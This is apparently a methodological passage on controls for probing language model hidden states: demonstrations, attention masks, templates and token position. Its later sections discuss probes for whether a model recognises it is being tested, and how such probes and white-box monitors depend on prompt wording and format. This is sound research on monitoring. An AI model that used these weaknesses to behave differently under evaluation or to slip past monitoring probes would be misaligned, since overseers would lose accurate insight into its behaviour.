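The method is of little use for comparing zero-shot with few-shot prompts. All the long prompts contain demonstrations and none of the short ones do, so a regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of demonstrations. The method works better within a set of few-shot prompts with retrieved examples. Prompt length can then vary with the examples and might itself predict the label, for instance if sicker patients have longer notes and the retriever matches these patients with one another.

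### Shuffled, flipped and random labels

The labels in the demonstrations are easy to change without affecting anything else. (Control tasks are different, because they shuffle the labels that the probe learns from.)

Shuffling the labels among the examples in a prompt tests whether it matters which example has which label. It doesn't change the number of positive labels, so a probe that counts labels would do equally well before and after the shuffle. When all the examples have the same label, as in many of Zhan and colleagues' prompts, shuffling leaves the prompt unchanged.

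With two classes, flipping every label preserves all the information in the labels. In the earlier worked example, counting the positive labels among five retrieved documents gave an AUROC of 0.90. After a flip, a newly trained probe could reach 0.90 again by learning weights of the opposite sign, so the flip is informative only if the original probe is not retrained. If that probe relied entirely on the count, its AUROC would fall to 0.10, whereas the AUROC of a probe that read only the target text would not change. A result in between is harder to interpret, since wrong labels can also change which task the model infers from the prompt.

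Giving each example a label by coin toss breaks the link between the count and the target's label, but it leaves the example texts unchanged. If the neighbours of a negative review are obviously negative, the model can encode that without any labels, and a probe can detect it.

Shuffling the labels in the demonstrations may change a model's hidden state even if its answer stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that shuffling the labels made little difference to the answers of small vision-language models. They suggest that these models hardly use the content of the demonstrations. A probe might still read the shuffled labels from the final token, even if the model ignores them when it answers.

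### Random examples and matched label counts

Replacing similar examples with random ones removes the link between the demonstrations and the target text while keeping the task, the format and roughly the length. If a newly trained probe does worse with random examples, the similar ones may have supplied information about the label. They may also have helped the model interpret the target text, since a restaurant review could be easier to interpret after other restaurant reviews than after reviews of vacuum cleaners. Random examples also add noise when the number of positive labels varies between prompts.

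To control for label counts, the researcher draws random examples for each target text with the same number of positive labels as the similar examples. Zhan and colleagues did this with patients, matching the number of deaths. Because the counts are the same, any remaining difference in results between similar and random examples must come from the texts of the examples or how they relate to the target text.

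In a probing study, matching the label counts of the demonstrations leaves the most obvious leak in place. If four of a patient's five neighbours died, the matched prompt also shows four deaths, and that number still helps to predict the patient's outcome. Matching can show whether similarity adds information beyond the count, but it can't rule out that the probe uses the count.

A mismatch test can use a single probe to measure the signal from both the target text and the examples. The researcher trains the probe on ordinary few-shot prompts, then tests it on prompts that combine the target text of patient A with the examples retrieved for a randomly chosen patient B. The probe gives each prompt one score, which the researcher compares with A's outcome and with B's. An AUROC well above 0.5 for A's outcome shows that the probe uses information from the target text, since the examples were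 chosen without regard to A. An AUROC above 0.5 for B's outcome shows that it uses information from the examples. The probe may do worse overall because its training data contained no mismatched prompts, so a low AUROC for A's outcome is weaker evidence than a high one.

### The demonstrations without the target text

A more direct check is to replace each target review with the same neutral placeholder and leave the rest of the prompt, including the demonstrations, unchanged. The researcher then records the state at the usual readout position and trains a new probe to predict the missing review's label. Any success on held-out reviews must come from the demonstrations.

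This test is useful only when the demonstrations vary. With one fixed set, every prompt is now identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. When the demonstrations are retrieved, the test can also detect more than a count of their labels would, because the hidden state may reflect their wording, order and similarity to one another.

A high score shows that a probe can read information about the label from the demonstrations, but not that the original few-shot probe used it. A low score doesn't rule out a leak. As described earlier, some attention heads compare the target text with the demonstrations and copy the labels of the closest matches, which they can't do when the target text is missing. The demonstration closest to a review might therefore be encoded much more strongly when the review is present.

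The demonstration-only state can also serve as the baseline in conditional probing, where it covers more of the demonstrations' content than a list of their labels would. Some of the information that the few-shot state adds to this baseline may still be labels that the model copied from the demonstrations most similar to the target text.

Researchers can also test whether the hidden state contains information about which demonstrations came before the target text. This test adapts the "origin control" in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which gave every position in a chain of reasoning its own random label, so that a probe could succeed only by using information about where a state came from. A researcher with 20 sets of demonstrations could give each set a random label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds on held-out target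 texts, the hidden state contains information that identifies the set. This is harmless if the sets are unrelated to the real labels. It is a serious problem if some sets appear mostly with positive texts, because a probe for the real labels could then rely on the demonstrations instead of the target text.

### A fresh draw for each target text

When every target text follows the same demonstrations, the result may depend on that set. Drawing a new random set for each text prevents the probe from relying on peculiarities of one set. To avoid the leaks described earlier, the demonstrations should come from a separate pool, and the number with each label should stay the same across sets.

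Drawing fresh demonstrations for each target adds variation to the hidden states. If the probe scores lower with fresh draws than with a fixed set, the changing examples probably made the property harder to decode, or the fixed set happened to be a good one. The lower score doesn't show that the fixed set leaked information, because a set that is the same for every target can't help the probe tell targets apart.

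Using several fixed sets of demonstrations helps to distinguish these explanations. In their study of models that process images, Wang and colleagues prepared ten sets for each combination of task and number of examples, balanced the labels where they could, and used each set with all the test questions. They could then report how much accuracy varied between sets, although some of that variation came from randomness in how the models generated answers. Reading a hidden state involves no such randomness, so in a probing study the variation would come from the demonstrations.

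A researcher can also run each target text with several different draws of demonstrations and measure how much the probe's score for that text changes. If 20% of the total variance in scores is between draws for the same text, the demonstrations account for about that share, and the other 80% reflects stable differences between the texts. With random draws, this variation makes the probe less accurate, and averaging each text's scores over the draws should recover some of the lost accuracy.

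### Blocking attention to the demonstrations

All of these controls change the prompt. Attention masking keeps the prompt as it is and prevents chosen tokens from attending to the demonstrations.

Ovcharov tested Llama 3.3 70B on 204 news texts. The model got 119 right (58.3%) without demonstrations and 114 (55.9%) with them. When Ovcharov set the final token's attention to the demonstrations to zero in every layer and head, the model got 121 right (59.3%). Ovcharov concludes that the content of the demonstrations reduced accuracy and that their length improved it. But a gain of two texts over the zero-shot prompt is too small to show that length helped, and the original loss of five texts was not statistically significant. The model's weights were also compressed to 4 bits, which may have affected the result.

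The larger problem for probing is that this mask closes only one route. Take a single attention head in one layer. Let α_j and v_j be the final token's attention weights and the values in the zero-shot prompt, and α′_j and v′_j the same quantities with demonstrations. If D stands for the demonstration tokens and X for all the others, the demonstrations change the head's output by

Σ_{j∈D} α′_j v′_j + Σ_{j∈X} (α′_j − α_j) v_j + Σ_{j∈X} α′_j (v′_j − v_j).

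These sums are, in order, what the final token takes directly from the demonstrations, the change in how it divides its attention among the other tokens, and the change in those tokens' values. Ovcharov's mask sets the first sum to zero but does not stop the change in values, because the words of the target text can still attend to the demonstrations. The final token then attends to those words and receives the demonstrations' influence indirectly. The words of the question after the target text also carry this influence, and could even pass on the labels.

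Evidence suggests that demonstrations change how a model processes the target text. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) compared a model's next-token predictions with and without demonstrations. The predictions differed greatly at the first tokens of the user's query, but less as the query went on. The hidden states may still differ later in the query, even where the predictions are similar.

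Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, measured how a fixed set of demonstrations changed the attention output at every token of the texts and answers that followed. For each layer, they fitted a linear rule that predicts this change from what attention computes without demonstrations. With no demonstrations in the prompt, building these rules into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised its mean accuracy on 12 tasks from 73.5% to 80.7%, compared with 78.6% for real demonstrations. Most of the benefit came from the part of the rule that varies with the input, so one constant vector added to every token describes the effect poorly. Because the effect differs between texts, it can change how a probe ranks them.

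A stricter mask stops every token after the demonstrations from attending to them, in every layer and head. No content from the demonstrations can then reach the target text, the question or the final token, directly or indirectly. Later tokens can still attend to any system message or instruction placed before the demonstrations.

In their study of function vectors, Wang and colleagues used a mask that does nearly the opposite of Ovcharov's. It lets the final token attend to the demonstrations but stops the target text from doing so, and it stops the demonstrations from attending to one another. Together, the two masks suggest four versions of the same prompt, and in each the words of the question follow the same attention rule as the target text.

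| Can the target text attend to the demonstrations? | Can the final token? | How the demonstrations can affect the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | By both routes, as in the ordinary few-shot prompt |
| Yes | No | Only through the target text and the question |
| No | Yes | Only directly |
| No | No | Only by pushing later tokens further along |

Training a probe on each version would show which route accounts for a gain from demonstrations. The last version is also a cleaner test of position than random text. In models such as Llama and Qwen, attention depends on the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. If nothing comes before the demonstrations, the strictly masked states should match the zero-shot states apart from rounding errors. If a system message comes first, the demonstrations still increase the target text's distance from it. If a probe does well on the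 strictly masked states but badly after random text, the random tokens themselves probably caused the drop.

Masks also have a drawback, because the model was not trained with such gaps in its attention. Their effect also depends on when they are applied. Blocking tokens before the attention weights are computed keeps the sum of the remaining weights at 1, while setting weights to zero afterwards lowers the sum and weakens the head's output.

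### Putting the target text first

With causal attention, there is a simpler way to keep demonstrations out of the target text's hidden states, which is to put them after it:

```
Review A: The soup arrived cold and nobody apologised.  <-- final full stop

Review B: We loved every dish.
Review B is positive.

Review C: The waiter forgot our order twice.
Review C is negative.

Review A is  <-- the model's answer
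```

The state at the full stop after "apologised" would be the same, apart from rounding, if the prompt ended there. A good probe score at that token therefore needs no control for the length, labels or content of the demonstrations.

For the probe alone, this order has no advantage over leaving the demonstrations out. It is useful for comparing the probe with the model's few-shot answer, because both come from the same run. In the numeral study by Yuchi and colleagues, they came from different prompts. But the unusual order may make the model's answers worse, so a researcher should compare them with answers from the ordinary order before treating a gap between probe and answer as evidence of hidden knowledge.

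Putting the demonstrations after the target text protects only the target text's own tokens. The state at the final "is" depends on all three reviews, so the demonstrations are as much of a confound there as before. The method also fails for models with bidirectional attention. Burns and colleagues read UnifiedQA's states from its encoder, where each token can attend to the whole input, so moving their misleading questions to the end would not have stopped those questions from affecting the probed states.

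## What the wording of a zero-shot prompt contributes

A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, but it still adds wording to the target text. This wording is the same for every text, so it can't reveal a text's label, but it can change how the model processes the text, just as new wording alone raised the AUROC of the model's answers in the cancer study. A good zero-shot score is therefore weaker evidence that the model encodes the property unprompted than a good score on the bare text.

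### Instructions, templates and chat formats

An instruction can name the property, which may lead the model to compute it or to gather it at the end of the prompt. With causal attention, the instruction can affect the representations of the text's tokens only if it comes before them.

The rest of the template also affects the state. A cue such as "Answer:" makes the next token the start of an answer, so the state at the colon has to help predict that answer, whereas the state at the end of a bare text has to help predict how the document continues.

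Models trained for conversation are also trained on a chat format, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight such models about themselves with and without this format. With it, 53% of the answers contained disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", compared with 36% without it. Maczan also averaged the middle-layer states in each condition and drew a line from the original base model to the chat model with its usual format. Without the format, the chat model was on average 38% of the way along this line. Some of the difference may come from the different answers the models wrote, but the change is large given that the weights and questions were the same.

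A chat format often includes a system message, which gives the model general instructions. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) used 19 system messages of five kinds with the same 100 queries. A linear classifier identified the kind of message from the change in a query's hidden state with a mean accuracy of 97.8% (chance was 21%). But the arrangement of the queries' hidden states relative to one another changed only in certain layers. So a prompt can leave a clear trace in a hidden state while hardly changing the differences between texts, which most probes depend on.

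*The Convergence Gap* (2026) treats input without the chat format as outside the distribution that chat models were trained on, so a poor score on bare text may partly reflect unfamiliar input. Putting the text alone in the user's turn, as Choo and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise, but it is not neutral because the chat format still cues the model to reply.

### The final token

Changing the template often changes which token the probe reads. That token is usually a full stop in a bare text, but in the Qwen3 prompts of *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) it is a line break that follows an empty space for the model's reasoning. The line break has no meaning of its own, but the model starts its answer from there.

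What a probe finds can depend on which token it reads. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt. The first mainly encoded whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model would refuse it. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe at the end of the prompt could appear to detect harmfulness when it was detecting refusal. The researchers also found that moving the hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless requests as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model treated the request as harmful.

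Even for bare text, the final full stop isn't always the best token to probe. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) copied the hidden states of selected tokens from one prompt into another. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, the words of the first sentence lost much of their influence at about the layer where its full stop had the most influence, as if the information had moved from the words to the full stop. In Gemma, the full stop had almost no influence.

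*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against the common assumption that the last token holds all the information about whether a statement is true. "Boston is in the US" becomes true when the country is named, and the model may not carry that signal forward to the full stop.

The last token is still a good default. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the probe score at the last token with the average and the highest scores over all tokens. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. For truthfulness in a Llama model, the last token gave an AUROC of 0.957, and using the highest score instead lowered this by 0.051. However, the directions came from last-token states, which gave that position an advantage. Averaging did not reduce performance for sentiment, perhaps because a review expresses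 sentiment throughout.

### Truth directions with and without a question

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi tested how an instruction affects truth probes. They gave four Llama and Gemma models true and false statements, either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". The statements ranged from simple facts about cities to counting tasks and sums with up to three operations. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, the main model.

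For simple facts, the directions of the bare-text and question probes were almost perpendicular. For sums and counting, the two directions were more alike in the last layers. Probes trained with differently worded questions, such as whether a statement was "TRUE or FALSE", had very similar directions. Adding a question therefore changed the direction much more than rewording the question did.

The bare-text probes also transferred unevenly to prompts with the question. On sums they lost only some accuracy. On simple facts they failed badly at some layers and did well at others, and on counting tasks they consistently did much worse. This goes beyond the context-sensitivity Schouten and colleagues found, because a question about correctness adds no evidence for or against the statement.

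Including a question also helped probes generalise. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare sums with two operations generalised poorly to simple facts, but with the various questions added, such probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 on those facts. In the Gemma models, the improvement was larger for probes trained on counting tasks.

The bare statement ended in a full stop and the question prompt in a colon, so the change in direction might have come from the punctuation. Poulis and colleagues checked this, and also tried prefixes that did not ask about truth:

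| Before the statement | After it | Direction compared with the bare-text probe |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Nearly perpendicular for simple facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Closely aligned |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with a question |
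| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with a question |

Adding the word "Answer" made a large difference, but the choice of punctuation mark made little. Without "Answer", the probe read the state at the statement's own full stop, where the preceding question hardly changed the direction. The last two prompts had as many tokens as the question prompt and also shifted the direction, though less. They kept "Answer:", so much of the shift probably comes from reading the state at an answer cue. A prompt with "Answer:" and no prefix would test this directly.

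Generalisation from one task to another improved only when the prompt included a question about truth. With the other prefixes, it was about the same as with bare statements.

### A different score, a different direction or lost information

When a prompt changes a probing result, researchers can easily confuse three findings:

| Finding | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The score changes | Probes trained separately on each prompt score differently |
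| The direction changes | Both probes do well on their own prompts, but at least one fails on the other's |
| The information disappears | No suitable probe beats chance, even with more labels and at other tokens and layers |

The truth study mainly supports the second finding. Probes could still separate true from false statements after the question, but often along a different direction than in the bare text.

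A low cosine similarity between two probes does not by itself show that the encoding changed. Suppose two numbers in a state are both high for true statements and low for false ones. If the first is noisier in one prompt and the second in the other, the two probes might each rely on a different number. Their weights would be perpendicular, yet each probe could still work fairly well on the other prompt. It therefore matters that Poulis and colleagues also tested transfer.

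The third finding is much harder to establish. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's state almost surely preserves the whole prompt in principle, so a failed probe can show only that the information is hard to extract.

Probes do sometimes transfer well. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes to identify which of five hidden concepts a model had learned, then tested them under other prompting conditions, including hints, refusals and reasoning. The probes remained highly accurate in many of them. But the researchers had trained the models on those concepts, which may have made the concepts unusually prominent regardless of the prompt.

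*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that a minimal prompt lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by an average of 11.1 points on the harder of its prediction tasks. Probes transferred from another model and recalibrated changed by about one point. The paper suggests that the strongest ordinary probes may use features that predict well but depend on the prompt's wording.

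### Relevant and irrelevant prompts

If an instruction helps by telling the model what to look for, relevant instructions should help more than irrelevant ones. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The tasks were detecting toxic comments, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote five prompts for each task and five made of random words, then trained probes on the models' states for the same texts with each kind of prompt.

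The table shows some of the results for last-layer states averaged over tokens. The scores are F1 for toxic comments and accuracy for film reviews, both in percent. The irrelevant prompts are about sentiment in the first task and toxicity in the second.

| Task and model | No prompt | Random words | Relevant prompt | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 |
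| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 61.17 | 61.87 | 61.68 | 61.24 |
| Toxic comments, GPT-2 | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.28 | 87.05 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.48 | 90.17 |

Relevant prompts had no consistent advantage. For toxic comments, BERT did as well with questions about sentiment as with questions about toxicity, RoBERTa did best with random words, and GPT-2 did best with no prompt at all. The other tasks showed no reliable pattern either.

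Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also processed each toxic or harmless comment without a prompt, then averaged its vector with a separate vector for the prompt. The F1 scores for BERT's last layer then all fell between 60.47 and 60.49. This fits the earlier calculation that adding the same vector to every text leaves a linear probe's ranking unchanged.

These results are a reason not to assume that a relevant question improves the encoding, but they may not apply well to current models. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy acknowledge that larger models trained to follow instructions might respond differently. The probes were also trained on 160,000 comments and 25,000 reviews, and Tillman and Mossing found that a question helps most when labels are scarce.

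David and Fomin ran a similar comparison on newer models, adding other instructions to their test of malicious and harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining what they meant, raised the AUROC by 3.6 points, almost as much as naming the real classes did. Adding an unrelated fact or an instruction to read carefully did not raise it.

Asking the model to classify seems to matter more than telling it the criterion. But the criterion still matters, since asking Llama to classify the request's grammar raised the AUROC by 2.0 points and asking about length lowered it by 1.6. Naming the real classes also helped the probe catch more malicious requests when it was limited to flagging 1% of harmless ones.

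### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), Noël studied a different kind of probe and asked whether larger models are better at recognising when they are being tested. To measure this, researchers often wrap tasks in text that announces an evaluation, wrap them again in text that describes ordinary use, and subtract one average hidden state from the other. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates test questions from real user requests.

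Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, which made 36 pairs, and put the same task text in each. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. The table shows the scores for three pairs that share an evaluation framing, for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
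|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would conclude that awareness of testing grows with model size, and one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

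With only four models, a correlation can be large by chance. Noël therefore split the scoring items into halves and found that the slopes for the 36 pairs correlated at 0.87 between the halves, after adjusting for the smaller samples. This means the slopes are not just noise from the choice of items. But both halves used the same four models, so the result does not show that any slope would hold for other models.

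The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Still, about 27% of the variance in the directions was shared by all the framings.

### How much of the score belongs to the model?

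Noël used generalizability theory to answer this question. The method splits the variation in a set of scores into parts due to the thing being measured (here, the model), the conditions of measurement (the framings and the items), and their interactions.

When model and framing interact, the ranking of the models depends on the framing. Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one framing and 0.30 with another, while model B scores 0.30 and 0.20. Both models average 0.25, and so do both framings, so all the variation is interaction. Testing more items would make each of the four scores more precise, but it would not show which model is better.

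In Noël's data for Qwen2.5, consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and items. For k framings and n sets of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the variances of the model's interactions with framings and items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means perfectly reliable, and researchers often aim for 0.80. With one framing and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541.

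Noël estimates that about nine framings would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. A stricter calculation, which treats the two halves of each pair separately, gives 56.

The exact percentages may not generalize across language models. The model's share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, and estimates from four to six models are imprecise. Wording also does not always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applied a similar analysis to ratings written by language models and found that the prompt, including its interaction with the model, contributed little compared with other sources.

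Noël's study contains no demonstrations, and its framings define the two classes, so changing a framing changes what the resulting direction contrasts. In an ordinary probing study of sentiment, by contrast, the labels come from the reviews, and the same template surrounds positive and negative ones, so we should expect the template to matter less. But in both kinds of study, if a result depends on the template, adding texts under the same template cannot average that dependence away.

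### Several templates, and one the probe hasn't seen

Suppose the AUROC of a sentiment probe varies between reasonable templates with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that testing on 1,000 reviews adds a sampling error of 0.01. With one template, the total uncertainty about the average over templates is

√(0.03² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.032.

Testing on 10,000 reviews reduces it only to about 0.030. Using five templates with the original 1,000 reviews reduces it to about 0.017, because the variation between templates partly averages out.

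Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the same point with simulated ratings. Repeated ratings from one prompt and one model agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94), but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five runs of the same prompt and model raised that reliability to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

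The templates have to set the same task. Kishore points out that a new wording that adds a criterion measures something different, while near-identical wordings can hide how much the result depends on wording. For restaurant reviews, a researcher could vary the order of "positive" and "negative", the layout, and the position of the question, but switching to "Would this customer return?" would change the task.

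Training the probe on several templates also helps. If a feature predicts the label in only one template, adding more reviews in that template won't stop the probe from using it, because it predicts their labels too. Training on several templates penalizes use of the feature, because it fails in some of them.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much a prompt's format can affect a probe's output. A probe trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests classified 94.5% of chat requests as evaluations when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. Training on both formats for both classes reduced this to 7.2%. But the test prompts had the same formats as the training prompts, and the chat requests all came from one dataset while the evaluation prompts came from others. The second probe may therefore have learned to distinguish the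 datasets rather than evaluation and ordinary use in general.

A template the probe has never seen makes a stronger test. With six templates, the researcher can train the probe on five, test it on the sixth with new reviews, and repeat this with each template held out in turn. The researcher should calculate the AUROC separately for each template, because a template that raises every score could distort a pooled ranking. If the probe fails on the held-out template, training a new probe on that template shows whether the property is still readable along another direction.

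This test covers only the kinds of wording in the set. If all six templates ask about sentiment, success on an unseen one shows that the probe works with a new question, but not that it works without any question. The researcher can test that by using the bare text as the unseen template.
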